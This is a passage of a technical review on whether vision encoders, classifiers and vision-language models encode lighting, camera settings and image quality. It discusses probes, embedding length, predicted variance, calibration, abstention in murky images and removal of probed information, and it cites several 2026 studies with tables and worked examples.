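Masking also leaves the edges of a photograph in place, and these are usually dark at night, so a probe could still associate dark edges with high ISO without detecting any noise.

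### Why exposure settings are not the light

The brightness of a photograph depends on the light coming from the scene and on three settings together:

brightness ∝ L t S / N²

where L is the strength of the light from the scene, t is the exposure time, S is the ISO and N is the aperture number. Suppose two equally bright photographs both have an exposure time of 1/250 of a second, one at f/8 and ISO 100 and the other at f/2 and ISO 1,600. The first lens setting admits a sixteenth as much light and the first ISO setting amplifies the signal a sixteenth as much, so the light in the first scene must be 256 times as strong. A probe that recovered the exposure time perfectly would give the same answer for both.

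Different lighting can also produce nearly identical photographs. If a lamp is a tenth as strong and the shutter stays open ten times as long, the sensor receives the same average number of photons from a still scene, and no model could identify the weaker lamp from the two photographs.

Aperture (N), exposure time (t) and ISO (S) together indicate the light if the camera aimed for a normal brightness, because scene luminance is then proportional to N²/(tS). But Ramos and colleagues trained a separate probe for each setting, so their results do not show that an encoder's embedding contains this combination. ISO alone is more closely related to signal quality than to lighting, since cameras mostly raise it when they have collected few photons. It is still only a rough guide to quality, because a phone and a camera with a large sensor produce different amounts of noise at the same ISO.

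Ramos and colleagues also tested probes on the dataset of Baek, Park and colleagues, who rephotographed existing images under different camera settings and lighting. Each probe had to choose among four values of ISO, aperture or shutter speed, and probes for all types of encoder did well above the 25% expected from guessing. The team attributes this to the wider range of settings, with ISO values from 200 to 12,800. Brightness may also have helped, because changing one setting on its own makes the picture lighter or darker. The dataset also varies the lighting, but the team only probed for the three camera settings.

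### Effects on similarity and recognition

Unlike a probe, a nearest-neighbour comparison detects a trace only if it is large enough to affect the distances between embeddings. Ramos and colleagues took each photograph's ten nearest neighbours and measured what share came from the same type of device, smartphone or conventional camera. The average was 70.0% for one CLIP model, 59.0% for a SigLIP model (another contrastive encoder) and 54.1% for DINOv2. If the two types are equally common, chance would give 50%.

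The photographs in this test were not masked, and people use phones and cameras for different subjects, so some of the 70% may come from what the pictures show.

To rule this out, the team photographed 730 scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with a digital camera. Most of the devices were older models. Given one photograph of a pair, each encoder had to find the other among distractors. Some encoders were almost perfect when the distractors came from the other type of device. All 47 did worse when the distractors came from the same type of device as the given photograph, and success could fall below 85%. The contrastive models were the most affected, and the self-supervised models were among the least affected.

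This experiment keeps the scene fixed, which a test of tracking must do, but it varies the lens, sensor and processing instead of the light. It shows that embeddings can depend more on how a picture was taken than on what is in it.

The team also tested whether such traces help or harm object recognition. They classified each test image by the classes of its nearest neighbours in a set of labelled images, and controlled the JPEG compression of every image. Accuracy rose when only the images of the correct class shared the test image's compression, and fell when only the images of the wrong classes did. In one example using a contrastive ConvNeXt model, four of the ten nearest neighbours were of the correct class when all the images had the same compression. This number rose to eight when only the correct class shared the test image's compression, and fell to two when only the wrong classes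 did.

Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the interpolation method mostly made little difference. Again, contrastive encoders were the most sensitive and self-supervised ones the least.

Accuracy dropped only slightly when the labelled images had a random mix of compression levels, or when they all differed from the test image in the same way. An ordinary robustness test alters all the test images alike, so it would miss most of the effect. Light could cause the same problem if it leaves similar traces. For example, if a collection contains mugs photographed at noon and bowls photographed at dusk, the nearest neighbours of a mug photographed at dusk may be bowls.

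### Where the traces come from

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, argue that encoders keep these traces because the traces help predict the labels in the training data. In about 40 million captioned photographs, they found that pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and that pictures of birds have different exposure times from pictures of kitchens. An encoder trained to match images to captions can use such differences.

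To test the idea, the team assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. They then trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of the dataset in which a chosen share of each class's images had the assigned setting and the rest had random ones. A probe for compression was close to chance when the share was zero, and its accuracy rose as the share increased. The team had not linked resizing, camera maker or aperture to the classes, but probes for these also improved, so the networks had become more sensitive to fine pixel detail in general.

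A second experiment used real camera settings. The team trained encoders on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs, in which the association between camera settings and topics was 0.166, 0.255 or 0.396 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger the association, the more the type of camera interfered with matching pictures of the same scene. Probe accuracy followed no such clear pattern, so here it was a poor indicator of how much the settings affected similarity.

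In all the ResNet-50 networks, the probe could easily decode compression after the second of the five blocks, and more easily after the third. In deeper blocks, its accuracy fell in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet but kept rising in the network trained with a strong link between compression and class. This fits the theoretical expectation that a network can encode a nuisance early and suppress it later, unless the nuisance helps predict the answer.

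Stojnić and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce the traces. First, they randomly changed colours, converted some images to grey and blurred others during training, as in DINOv2. Second, they added a linear layer to a finished encoder and trained the layer to make a compression classifier fail while keeping the embedding close to the original. This table gives the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. The camera gap is the difference in success rate between the two kinds of distractor in the matched-pairs test, in percentage points.

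| Method | Compression probe | Maker probe | Aperture probe | Object recognition | Camera gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.3% | 23.8% | 11.9% | 78.2% | 3.5 |
| Random colour and blur | 30.7% | 21.4% | 11.1% | 77.3% | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 11.4% | 77.2% | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 10.5% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 11.1% | 5.9% | 0.1% | – |

The added layer targeted only compression, but it also made the camera's maker harder to decode. With both methods, the effect of compression on object recognition fell from 2.7 points to 0.3, yet the probe could still decode compression well above chance. Information can therefore remain decodable after it has almost stopped affecting recognition. The accuracy of the probe for aperture, which helps control how much light reaches the sensor, hardly changed.

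### Probes for degraded images

Probes can target image damage more directly. Durbha, Tmar and colleagues (2026), in *Spatially Localized Image Degradation Embeddings for Image Quality Assessment*, tested four frozen encoders originally trained to represent image quality. They used software to add eight kinds of distortion, including blur, noise, compression and changes in contrast or saturation. They applied the distortions to arbitrary images, so the probes could not infer the label from an image's subject. They trained the probes on 135,000 images and tested them on distorted versions of 5,000 others.

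The main question was whether a probe could identify damage to only part of an image. The small regions in the table were a quarter to a half of the image's width and height, or about 6 to 25% of its area. The last row is for the encoder the researchers built to represent local damage.

| Encoder | Whole image damaged | Small region damaged | Small region, probe also trained on local damage |
|---|---|---|---|
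| CONTRIQUE | 80.3% | 14.7% | 30.3% |
| Re-IQA | 88.0% | 9.7% | 43.8% |
| ARNIQA | 77.7% | 14.3% | 20.6% |
| TRIQA | 75.2% | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| SLIDE-IQA | 91.9% | 18.1% | 87.7% |

Durbha and colleagues describe the low scores in the third column as a blind spot of the four existing encoders. The last column suggests that the probes were partly responsible. Re-IQA's embeddings were the same in both tests, yet a probe trained on local damage identified it more than four times as often. The same change in training raised SLIDE-IQA's score from 18.1% to 87.7%. A probe may therefore fail because it was trained on the wrong examples, even when the embedding contains the information.

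Light raises the same problem, because a shadow or a lamp often affects only part of a scene. A probe trained on photographs that are dark all over may miss a face in shadow, even if the encoder represents the shadow clearly. However, none of the eight distortions changed the light on a scene. The encoders were also trained specifically to represent distortions, so their results do not indicate how well a general encoder such as CLIP would do.

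### Relighting and removing the effects of light

Some researchers pass frozen features to a large trained network instead of a linear probe and measure how much the features help with a task that involves light. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about DINOv2.

In *Relighting as a Probe of Visual Priors via Augmented Latent Intrinsics*, Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied relighting, in which a model redraws one photograph under the light of another. They added features from different frozen encoders to the same relighting model and kept everything else fixed. In *DINOLight*, Oh, Kwon and Cho (2026) worked on the opposite task, in which a network turns a photograph with uneven light and shadows from several sources into an evenly lit version.

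Both studies report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the output with a real photograph of the target. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(mean squared error)

so a higher value is better, and a gain of 3 decibels (dB) means about half the squared error.

| Task | Frozen features added | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Relighting | None | 17.55 |
| Relighting | DINOv2 | 15.79 |
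| Relighting | CLIP | 16.13 |
| Relighting | DINOv3 | 16.15 |
| Relighting | MAE | 17.99 |
| Relighting | RADIOv2.5 | 18.34 |
| Evening out the light | None | 19.69 |
| Evening out the light | DINOv2, layers 1, 6 and 12 | 22.60 |

DINOv2 features increased the squared error of relighting by about half, but cut the error of evening out the light by about half. The two tasks use different datasets, so errors can be meaningfully compared only within a task.

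Xing and colleagues explain their result as a trade-off in which training for recognition makes encoders discard fine details of colour, shading and texture needed for relighting. They argue that MAE keeps these details because it is trained to reconstruct pixels. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. MAE improved PSNR but lowered a measure of structural similarity from 0.553 to 0.485. RADIOv2.5, which was trained to imitate several other encoders, improved both measures even though it is strong at recognition.

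The relighting scores are also an indirect measure of whether an encoder represents light. The relighting model uses the frozen features in its description of the scene, which training pushes to stay the same under every light. It computes a separate code for the new light from the other photograph. DINOv2 could therefore lower the score because its features lack detail about materials, or because they vary with the light in a way that disrupts the description.

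Oh and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's shallow layers depend on the lighting and its deep layers do not. Their evidence is coloured pictures of the features, not a probe. When they gave their restoration network features from a single layer at a time, the first layer raised the PSNR to 22.21 dB, the sixth to 20.61 and the twelfth to 22.06. The first and last layers were about equally useful, which is compatible with the first indicating where the shadows fall and the last indicating what the objects are. But the network also receives the photograph and could locate the shadows without DINOv2.

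The 2.9 dB gain also exaggerates the advantage over other methods, because the version without DINOv2 was weak. With longer training, the full system reached 22.79 dB, compared with 22.12 dB for the best earlier method tested. *CANDLE* (2026), a system for removing coloured lighting, provides some further support, because DINOv3 features worked better in it than information about surface geometry.

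Both results can be right. A network that evens out the light benefits from features that identify an object despite the shadow across it, while one that relights a metal toaster needs fine detail about the surface to place new highlights. Neither result shows how accurately a linear probe could recover the light from DINOv2's embedding.

### Controls for a lighting probe

A direct test would photograph the same scenes under several lights, train the probe on some scenes and test it on others. If every scene appears equally often under each light, the subject of a photograph gives no information about its label. One dataset that Xing and colleagues used would suit this test. It has 985 scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, so randomly guessing the condition would be correct 4% of the time.

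Experiments also need to control the camera settings. If the settings are fixed, a weaker lamp makes the picture darker, and the probe may only be reading average brightness. Automatic exposure corrects most of that difference, so the probe has to rely on noise, blur or other effects of dim light. Testing both setups would show whether the probe detects more than average brightness.

A raw-pixel baseline tests whether the encoder adds anything to what is easy to read from the image. A linear classifier on the pixels can measure average brightness, which is a weighted sum of pixel values, but it can't measure noise this way because noise raises some pixels and lowers others, and the changes cancel out on average. A fair baseline should therefore also include simple statistics such as the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels.

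**An untrained network** with the same architecture is a harder baseline to beat, as the random network in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues suggests. For a noise probe, suppose a unit computes the difference between two neighbouring pixels on a plain surface, and outputs zero whenever the difference is negative. If the noise in that difference follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the unit's average output is

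σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

Some units double their output when the noise doubles, so a linear probe could estimate the noise level from the average of many such units. Random weights also produce plenty of these units, so researchers can credit training only with how much more accurate the probe is on the trained network than on the untrained one.

**A random-label task** measures how much a probe can memorise. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced this control in 2019 for language models. They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. Since the labels had no meaning, the probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

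For light, researchers could take several shots of each scene under each lamp and give every combination of scene and lamp a random label. They would then train a probe on some of the shots and test it on the others. If the probe scored 95% on the real lighting labels and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, would be only 5 points, and it could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorizing the combinations. If it scored 20% on the random labels, its selectivity would be 75 points.

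A probe cannot predict random labels for scenes it has never seen, so the random-label control is most useful when the same scenes appear in training and testing. Scenes may have appeared in both in the test on rephotographed images, because Ramos and colleagues split those photographs at random.

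## Signals a model gives about its own input: embedding length, variance, confidence and verbal report

Researchers have to train linear probes on photographs with known lighting or camera settings. Other signals of input quality may be part of a model's ordinary output. Every embedding has a length, classifiers assign a probability to each label, and vision-language models can respond that a picture is too unclear. Such a signal may track the lighting condition, image signal quality or expected error. It may arise from ordinary training, or only because researchers trained the model to produce it.

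### Why clear images can have longer embeddings

A classifier usually computes a score for each class from the embedding z and a list of weights w for that class:

score = w · z = |w| |z| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two lists. If every w has length 1, the score is the length of the embedding times the cosine of the angle. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class.

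Suppose a model has only two classes, "mug" and "bowl". The embedding of a clear photograph of a mug has a cosine of 0.9 with "mug" and 0.1 with "bowl". The embedding of a blurred photograph of the same mug has a cosine of 0.4 with "mug" and 0.6 with "bowl", so the model misclassifies it as a bowl.

| Photograph | Length | "Mug" score | "Bowl" score | Probability of "mug" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
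| Clear | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 83% | 0.18 |
| Clear | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 98% | 0.02 |
| Blurred | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 40% | 0.91 |
| Blurred | 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 27% | 1.31 |

A longer embedding widens the gap between the two class scores, whichever is higher. This lowers the loss for the clear photograph and raises it for the misplaced one. Length never changes which class scores higher, so it affects the model's confidence but not its answer.

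In use, a network has no label that reveals whether it has misplaced an image. But training can teach it to give short embeddings to the kinds of image it often misplaces. Suppose the two cosines always differ by 0.8, and the network puts images of a certain kind on the correct side with probability a. The average loss is lowest when the model's confidence equals a, which happens at the length

|z| = ln(a / (1 − a)) / 0.8

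This is about 5.7 for clear photographs that the network places correctly 99% of the time, and about 1.1 for blurred ones that it places correctly 70% of the time.

By this reasoning, an embedding's length should depend on expected error rather than on the lighting, so a dim photograph that the network places as reliably as a bright one should have an equally long embedding. Training doesn't have to make length vary with expected error, though, because a network can also lower its confidence by making the two cosines more alike.

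### Embedding length in face recognition

The early evidence came from networks that nobody had trained to represent quality. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016) examined two face-recognition networks using 24,502 images of 500 people, judging image quality by eye. In one network, the 129 images with the shortest embeddings had extreme views, hidden faces, blur, distortion or no identifiable face. Samples with longer embeddings looked progressively better.

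Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Contraction Mapping of Feature Norms for Classifier Learning*, explained the link with an argument like the one above. They tested it on networks for handwritten digits, faces and lung nodules, comparing the 20% of test images with the shortest embeddings with the other 80%. Human observers judged the images with the shortest embeddings to be generally poorer in quality. The networks were also less accurate on these images, at 84.9% against 96.7% for nodules and 98.3% against 99.6% for faces, though the gap for digits was only about 0.3 points.

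A later study complicates this explanation. In *MagFace*, Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021) plotted embedding length against loss for 512 faces in a network trained with the ordinary softmax loss, and found almost no relationship. Ordinary training therefore does not guarantee a strong link between the two. The result does not directly contradict the findings on test images, because these were training images, which the network may already have learned to place correctly.

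The explanation also doesn't apply to many newer face-recognition networks. Their training rescales every embedding to the same length before computing the loss, so the original length doesn't affect the loss. Yet *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) found that length was related to image quality in networks of this kind. It compared the lengths of 1,534 embeddings with scores from BRISQUE, a program that rates a picture's quality without a clean original for comparison. The correlation was 0.52 by the end of training. Throughout training, length was more closely related to the BRISQUE score than the network's probability for the correct person was.

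Parde and colleagues speculate that strong feature values reflect robust information about identity, which might explain this. For example, a unit that responds to a certain eye shape may respond only weakly when blur hides the eyes. An image with few recognisable features would then have a short embedding whatever loss function the model was trained with, and length would follow signal quality more directly than the softmax argument implies. A correlation of 0.52 still leaves about 73% of the variation in the quality score unexplained.

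Meng and colleagues designed a training method, MagFace, to link embedding length to image quality. Face-recognition training often includes a margin, an extra angle by which an embedding must be closer to the correct person than to anyone else. MagFace sets a larger margin for longer embeddings, but adds a separate term to the loss that rewards length. The loss is therefore lowest with a long embedding for a clear face and a short one for a poor image. They proved that, under certain conditions, the best length for a face increases as its embedding moves closer to the correct person and further from others. The method needs no quality labels, and the length tracks how easily the network can recognise the face.

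Kim and colleagues instead used the link between embedding length and image quality that had arisen on its own. Their training method emphasises difficult faces when the embedding is long and easy ones when it is short. The network can probably still learn from a difficult image of high quality, but a difficult image of low quality may not contain enough information to identify anyone.

### Newer scores for faces and fingermarks

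Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2025) argue in *TransFIRA* that a quality score should be specific to the encoder that will use the image. They measure how recognisable a face is by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that person's average embedding. They add one layer to a pretrained encoder and train the whole network to predict this similarity from a single image.

On surveillance footage, the new method's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true similarities, compared with 0.14 for the embedding length from MagFace. The new method had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on footage from the same collection. On a set of web images and videos, the correlations were much closer, at 0.61 and 0.57 respectively.

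When the team trained only the added layer, the correlation on surveillance footage was 0.49. Changing the encoder as well raised it to 0.86. The full system is good evidence that a network can learn to predict its own kind of error, but weaker evidence that an ordinary face encoder already contains such a prediction.

Tu and colleagues also blurred the web images in software. Light blur left the average similarity at 0.634 and slightly improved the results for some images, so a loss of signal quality does not always increase expected error. Heavy blur lowered the average to 0.487. It also made the predictions less reliable when they were most needed, as their rank correlation with the truth fell from 0.62 without blur to 0.31.

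Oblak, Haraksim and Peer (2026), in *AFID*, applied embedding length to fingermarks, the partial and often smudged prints that investigators recover from crime scenes. They trained an encoder with the MagFace loss, which requires every training image to be labelled with the finger it came from. Images with no visible ridges have no such label, so an encoder trained without them might give them embeddings of any length. They therefore added images without ridges and trained the encoder to give them a length of about 5, below the usual minimum of 10.

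The test of the resulting score discarded the lowest-scoring marks first and measured how quickly identification errors fell. On a scale where 0 is the ideal order and 1 is an uninformative one, embedding length scored 0.259, averaged over three datasets and three matching systems. A separate predictor trained on the judgments of ten fingerprint examiners scored 0.202, and the product of the two scored 0.182. Embedding length, which is learned through recognition, was therefore useful but missed something that the examiners' judgments captured.

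None of these studies isolated the effect of light. In the images that Parde and colleagues used, still photographs typically had better lighting and higher resolution than video frames. Tu and colleagues varied only blur. Oblak and colleagues randomly changed brightness and contrast during training, which tends to make an encoder less sensitive to either. To test the effect of light directly, researchers would photograph the same faces under several lamps and measure embedding length and recognition errors. They would have to record length separately from cosine similarity, which does not depend on it.

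### Predicted variance and the choice of views

Some encoders output a variance as well as an embedding. The variance describes how precisely the encoder has determined the embedding from the image. *Illumination-Aware Active Perception for Spacecraft Inspection* (Valluri and Riviere, 2026) uses this variance to decide which views of a space station are good enough.

Their model is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. For each of 32 numbers, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance, and the reconstruction starts from values drawn at random from those distributions. One term in the training loss pushes the variance down, because random variation in the numbers makes the reconstruction less accurate. Another term pushes each variance towards 1. An almost black patch has little detail to lose, so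 its variance can stay near 1 without adding much reconstruction error. Training without quality labels can therefore still produce a variance that rises when visible detail disappears.

The system converts the variance σ² into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + σ²)

A variance of 0.25 gives a score of 0.8, and a variance of 4 gives 0.2.

In a simulation, a small spacecraft had to inspect points on the surface of the Lunar Gateway station. Valluri and Riviere compared their score with two rules that used only geometry, one of which also calculated how much sunlight should reach each point. The table gives each point's brightness in the camera image, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the system first counted the point as inspected.

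| Rule for accepting a view | Mean brightness | Share above 0.25 | Share at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and line of sight | 0.04 | 6.0% | 83.5% |
| Line of sight and calculated sunlight | 0.02 | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Variance score | 0.57 | 81.6% | 0% |

The score clearly led the spacecraft to accept better-lit views. But the viewpoint and the light changed together as the spacecraft moved, and the study has no measurements of variance for a fixed view under different light. Neither rival rule used the camera image. A rule that simply rejected dark patches might have done as well as the variance score.

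Some evidence suggests that the variance score did more than select the brightest view. The line-of-sight rule happened to accept 12 points at a brightness above 0.25, and their mean brightness was 0.66. For the same points, the variance score chose views with a mean brightness of 0.50. The variance is probably closest to signal quality, but Valluri and Riviere point out that a high value may reflect either an ambiguous image or the limits of the model and its training.

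### Confidence and calibration in poor light

A classifier's confidence is an estimate of its expected error. Ordinary training produces it, but it may no longer match the model's accuracy on unfamiliar images.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). As *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) explains, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

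ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 90%, of which 54 are correct, and 40 answers with an average confidence of 60%, of which 20 are correct. The first bin has no gap, and the second has a gap of 0.1. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

A model can be calibrated on average but not in dim light, so researchers need to calculate the ECE separately for each lighting condition. Such measurements are scarce. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested image classifiers on digitally altered pictures and found that calibration generally got worse as the alterations grew stronger. However, their "brightness" alteration makes pictures brighter, not darker, and does not add the noise of a dim photograph. The classifiers are also several generations old.

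Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor*, provide indirect evidence from a simulated self-driving car. They adapted a diffusion model to redraw the car's camera image as if the light were neutral and even. An object detector then looks for obstacles in the new image. To save computing power, the system is supposed to start relighting when the detector's highest confidence for any object in the frame falls below 0.3, and to stop when it rises above 0.5.

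A reliable signal for when to relight an image would be useful because relighting can also make detection worse. On simulated street scenes, relighting every image raised the detector's F1 score, which penalizes both missed objects and false alarms, from 0.681 to 0.855 in fog but lowered it from 0.927 to 0.864 at sunset.

In the driving test, the car drove around a racetrack with about 90 traffic cones per lap. The team had trained the detector only on daylight images from the simulator.

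| Light | Collision rate without relighting | Collision rate with constant relighting |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 22.5% | – |
| Sunset | 32.8% | 21.4% |
| Night | 32.6% | 24.6% |

Xu and colleagues then applied the trigger to recordings of the detector's confidence from laps at sunset, and found that it would have switched on the relighting for only 0.4% of frames. They present this as a large reduction in computing power. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the recordings give the detector's confidence on the original images. If they do, the result also suggests that confidence missed most of the problem, because the car without relighting hit cones about 46% more often at sunset than by day.

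The choice of signal may be partly responsible. The highest confidence in a frame reflects only one detection, so if the detector finds a nearby cone with 80% confidence and misses another entirely, the trigger stays off. Low confidence also has harmless causes, such as an empty road.

The paper tested the trigger on old recordings and never used it to control the car, so the trigger's effect on safety is unknown. The paper lists 23.4 collisions per lap with the trigger and 30.4 with constant relighting, but the trigger could not have changed what the car hit in those recordings. The paper's main driving test also gives a different figure for constant relighting at sunset, 19.4 collisions per lap.

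### A score for whether a robot's actions would stay the same

Researchers can train a model to predict how much the light will disturb it, instead of relying on confidence. *TipDex-VTLA* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot hand that uses camera images, touch sensors and written instructions. When the predicted score is low, the robot makes larger corrections based on touch.

They trained the score in four steps:

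1. They took a camera image in normal light and made a second version with different lighting in software. The second version was darker, brighter, lit from another direction, unevenly lit or unchanged, with equal probability.
2. They ran the robot's frozen control model on both images, with the same instruction, touch readings, hand position and random noise.
3. They measured the mean squared error (MSE) between the two planned sequences of actions, and converted it into a target, q = exp(−MSE / λ), where λ sets the scale.
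4. They trained a small network to predict q from the control model's internal activity on the second image alone.

The target is 1 if the two plans are identical, about 0.37 if the MSE equals λ, and about 0.14 if the MSE is twice λ. After training, the robot no longer needs a well-lit version of the scene for comparison, whereas measuring representation drift would require one.

The score predicts whether a plan is stable when the light changes, not whether it is correct, as Ge and colleagues state. Suppose the control model would reach 3 centimetres to the left of an egg in both normal and dim light. The two plans agree, so the target is 1 although both would fail. A robot might also plan to grasp a bottle from the left in one light and from the right in the other. Both plans could work, but the target would be low because they differ. The score therefore covers at most the part of the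 expected error that a change in light would cause.

In tests, the average score fell as the team darkened or brightened images from their normal exposure by up to three steps, a factor of eight, in either direction. The score therefore responds to light when the scene is fixed, but this doesn't show that it measures the effect on the robot's actions, because a network that detected only unusual brightness would give a similar result. A stronger test would compare equally dark images that disturb the actions by different amounts.

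The score made a large difference to the robot's performance. The team tested the robot on moving an egg, picking up a grape, pulling out a tissue and pouring mung beans, with 20 trials per task in each kind of light. The unfamiliar lighting included dim, bright, coloured and one-sided light.

| Version | Success in standard light | Success in unfamiliar light |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.5% | 73.8% |
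| Without the reliability score | 85.0% | 42.5% |

In unfamiliar light, the robot succeeded in 59 of 80 trials with the score and 34 of 80 without it. The score raised the success rate by 50 percentage points for picking up a grape but only 5 for pulling out a tissue. Since it mattered little in standard light, it probably helped the robot decide when to rely more on touch. But the team did not compare it with a simpler signal, such as the average brightness of the camera image, that might have served the same purpose.

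### Whether vision-language models report that they cannot see

A vision-language model can report poor image quality in words, or decline to answer. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested five small models on foggy and underwater images of decreasing visibility. The answer choices included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide".

Four of the models abstained more often as their accuracy fell. In fog with a visibility of 7.8 metres, they abstained on 85 to 97% of the questions. As the fog thickened, the rise in abstentions reached its halfway point at about the same visibility as the fall in accuracy did, or slightly before. This suggests that the models' reports follow expected error to some extent.

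The result depended on the option's wording. When the option was "I don't know", one of the four models, Qwen-2B, chose it for only 53% of the questions in the same fog, compared with 85% with the other wording. Under water, it never chose "I don't know" for more than 30% of the questions. Two of the others were just as cautious with either wording. The fifth model, Smol-2.2B, chose the "too unclear" option for 96% of the questions about clear images, so that choice indicated almost nothing about image quality.

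A model that fails to report poor quality may still have information about it. Offering the option "too unclear" may prompt the model to use information it would otherwise leave out of its answer, because the option names a possible fault in the image. But a model may also choose this option because of a bias toward its wording, without having any information that the image is poor.

Models may be much less cautious when nobody offers them a way to decline. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tested an extreme case by asking models questions about a scene without giving them an image. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused to answer. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 spatial reasoning questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions. It had no visual information for either kind of question, so the quality of the input alone does not explain its refusals.

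Models also have difficulty declining the right questions. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on views that hid an object, so that nobody could answer the question from the image, and on views that gave a misleading impression of the space. It measured precision, the share of a model's refusals that fell on these difficult cases, and recall, the share of the difficult cases that the model refused. No model exceeded 55% on both measures for either kind of view. Some models refused often and caught more of the difficult cases, but they also refused many ordinary questions. The images in difficult cases could be sharp, so this tests expected error more than signal quality.

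A model can also be right to refuse but give the wrong reason. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), a study of the gap between what models represent and whether they abstain, scores the refusal and the reason separately. One language model judges whether a response declines to answer because the image lacks evidence, and another judges whether the response correctly identifies the missing evidence. For a dark photograph of a mug, "I can't tell the colour because it is too dark" would pass both tests, but "I can't tell because there is no mug" would pass only the first.

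None of these four studies varied the lighting. *DarkQA* (2025) did test vision-language models on indoor scenes with simulated low light, but it instructed them to choose exactly one of the listed answers. It can therefore measure how much accuracy falls in the dark, but not whether the models would become more cautious. Fog and murky water reduce contrast and hide distant objects, while dim light mainly increases noise relative to the signal, so a model that is cautious in fog may not be cautious in the dark.

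A test for low light would need to separate darkness from loss of information. A long exposure of a moonlit room can be dark but almost free of noise, while a brightened snapshot of the same room can be very noisy. If a model reports that the first is too dark to answer and then answers confidently and wrongly about the second, its verbal reports depend on brightness rather than signal quality. Researchers would also have to ask about a picture's contents separately from its quality, because a model could correctly describe a picture as dark without becoming any more cautious about what it shows.

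## Whether the model uses what it encodes: evidence from interventions

Information that a probe can read from a model may have no effect on what the model does. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from BERT, a language model that predicts words. A linear probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. When the researchers removed this information from BERT's last layer, its accuracy at predicting words rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about parts of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%.

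The result held only when BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing the same phrase information lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for removing random information. A vision model might likewise use the lighting information it encodes when it names a mug's colour, but not when it labels the object as a mug.

### Disturbing an answer and adjusting confidence

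A model's encoding of poor light can affect its output in two ways. It can distort the answer, for example by making the model more likely to label a mug at dusk "bowl" because the bowls in the training data were darker. Camera traces distort object recognition in a similar way. The encoding can also change how much the model relies on the image, so that the model becomes less confident in "mug", declines to answer or gives more weight to another source such as touch.

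Disturbance and adjustment both change the model's behavior, but only adjustment shows that the model represents the quality of its input. A disturbance may just be an unwanted side effect of the lighting.

A drop in the probability of "mug" could occur because the model's record of the light adjusts its confidence or because the record disturbs its answer, so researchers have to compare confidence with accuracy over many images. Suppose a model is right on 98% of bright photographs and 70% of dim ones, and its average confidence matches its accuracy in each condition. Researchers then remove its record of the light. If the record only adjusted confidence, accuracy should stay the same while confidence moves to a similar level in both conditions, perhaps 84%. If the record only disturbed answers, accuracy on the dim photographs should improve.

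### Zeroing channels and projecting out a direction

The simplest way to remove information is to set part of the network's activity to zero:

1. Find the channels whose activity differs most between two kinds of image.
2. Set those channels to zero while the network processes an image.
3. Let the later layers run as usual, and compare the output with the normal one.
4. Repeat with the same number of random channels, because almost any damage can make a network worse.

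A record of the light may instead be spread over many channels that also carry other information. Elazar and colleagues therefore remove a direction found by a linear probe. If w is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, the new embedding is

h′ = h − (w · h) w

Suppose a model's embeddings contain two numbers each.

| Object | Noon | Dusk | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | (5, 1) | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
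| Bowl | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Plate | (4, 4) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |

The two numbers add up to at least 6 at noon and at most 4 at dusk, so a probe can read the lighting from their sum. The probe's direction w is about (0.71, 0.71). Removing this direction subtracts the average of the two numbers from each. For the mug, the average is 3 at noon and 1 at dusk, and both photographs become (2, −2).

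After one direction is removed from a real embedding, a new probe may still find the lighting in another. Elazar and colleagues use iterative nullspace projection, which trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The table also shows **damage to other information**. The bowl and the plate now have the same embedding, so the model can no longer tell them apart. A researcher who saw only the drop in accuracy might conclude that the model had been using information about the light.

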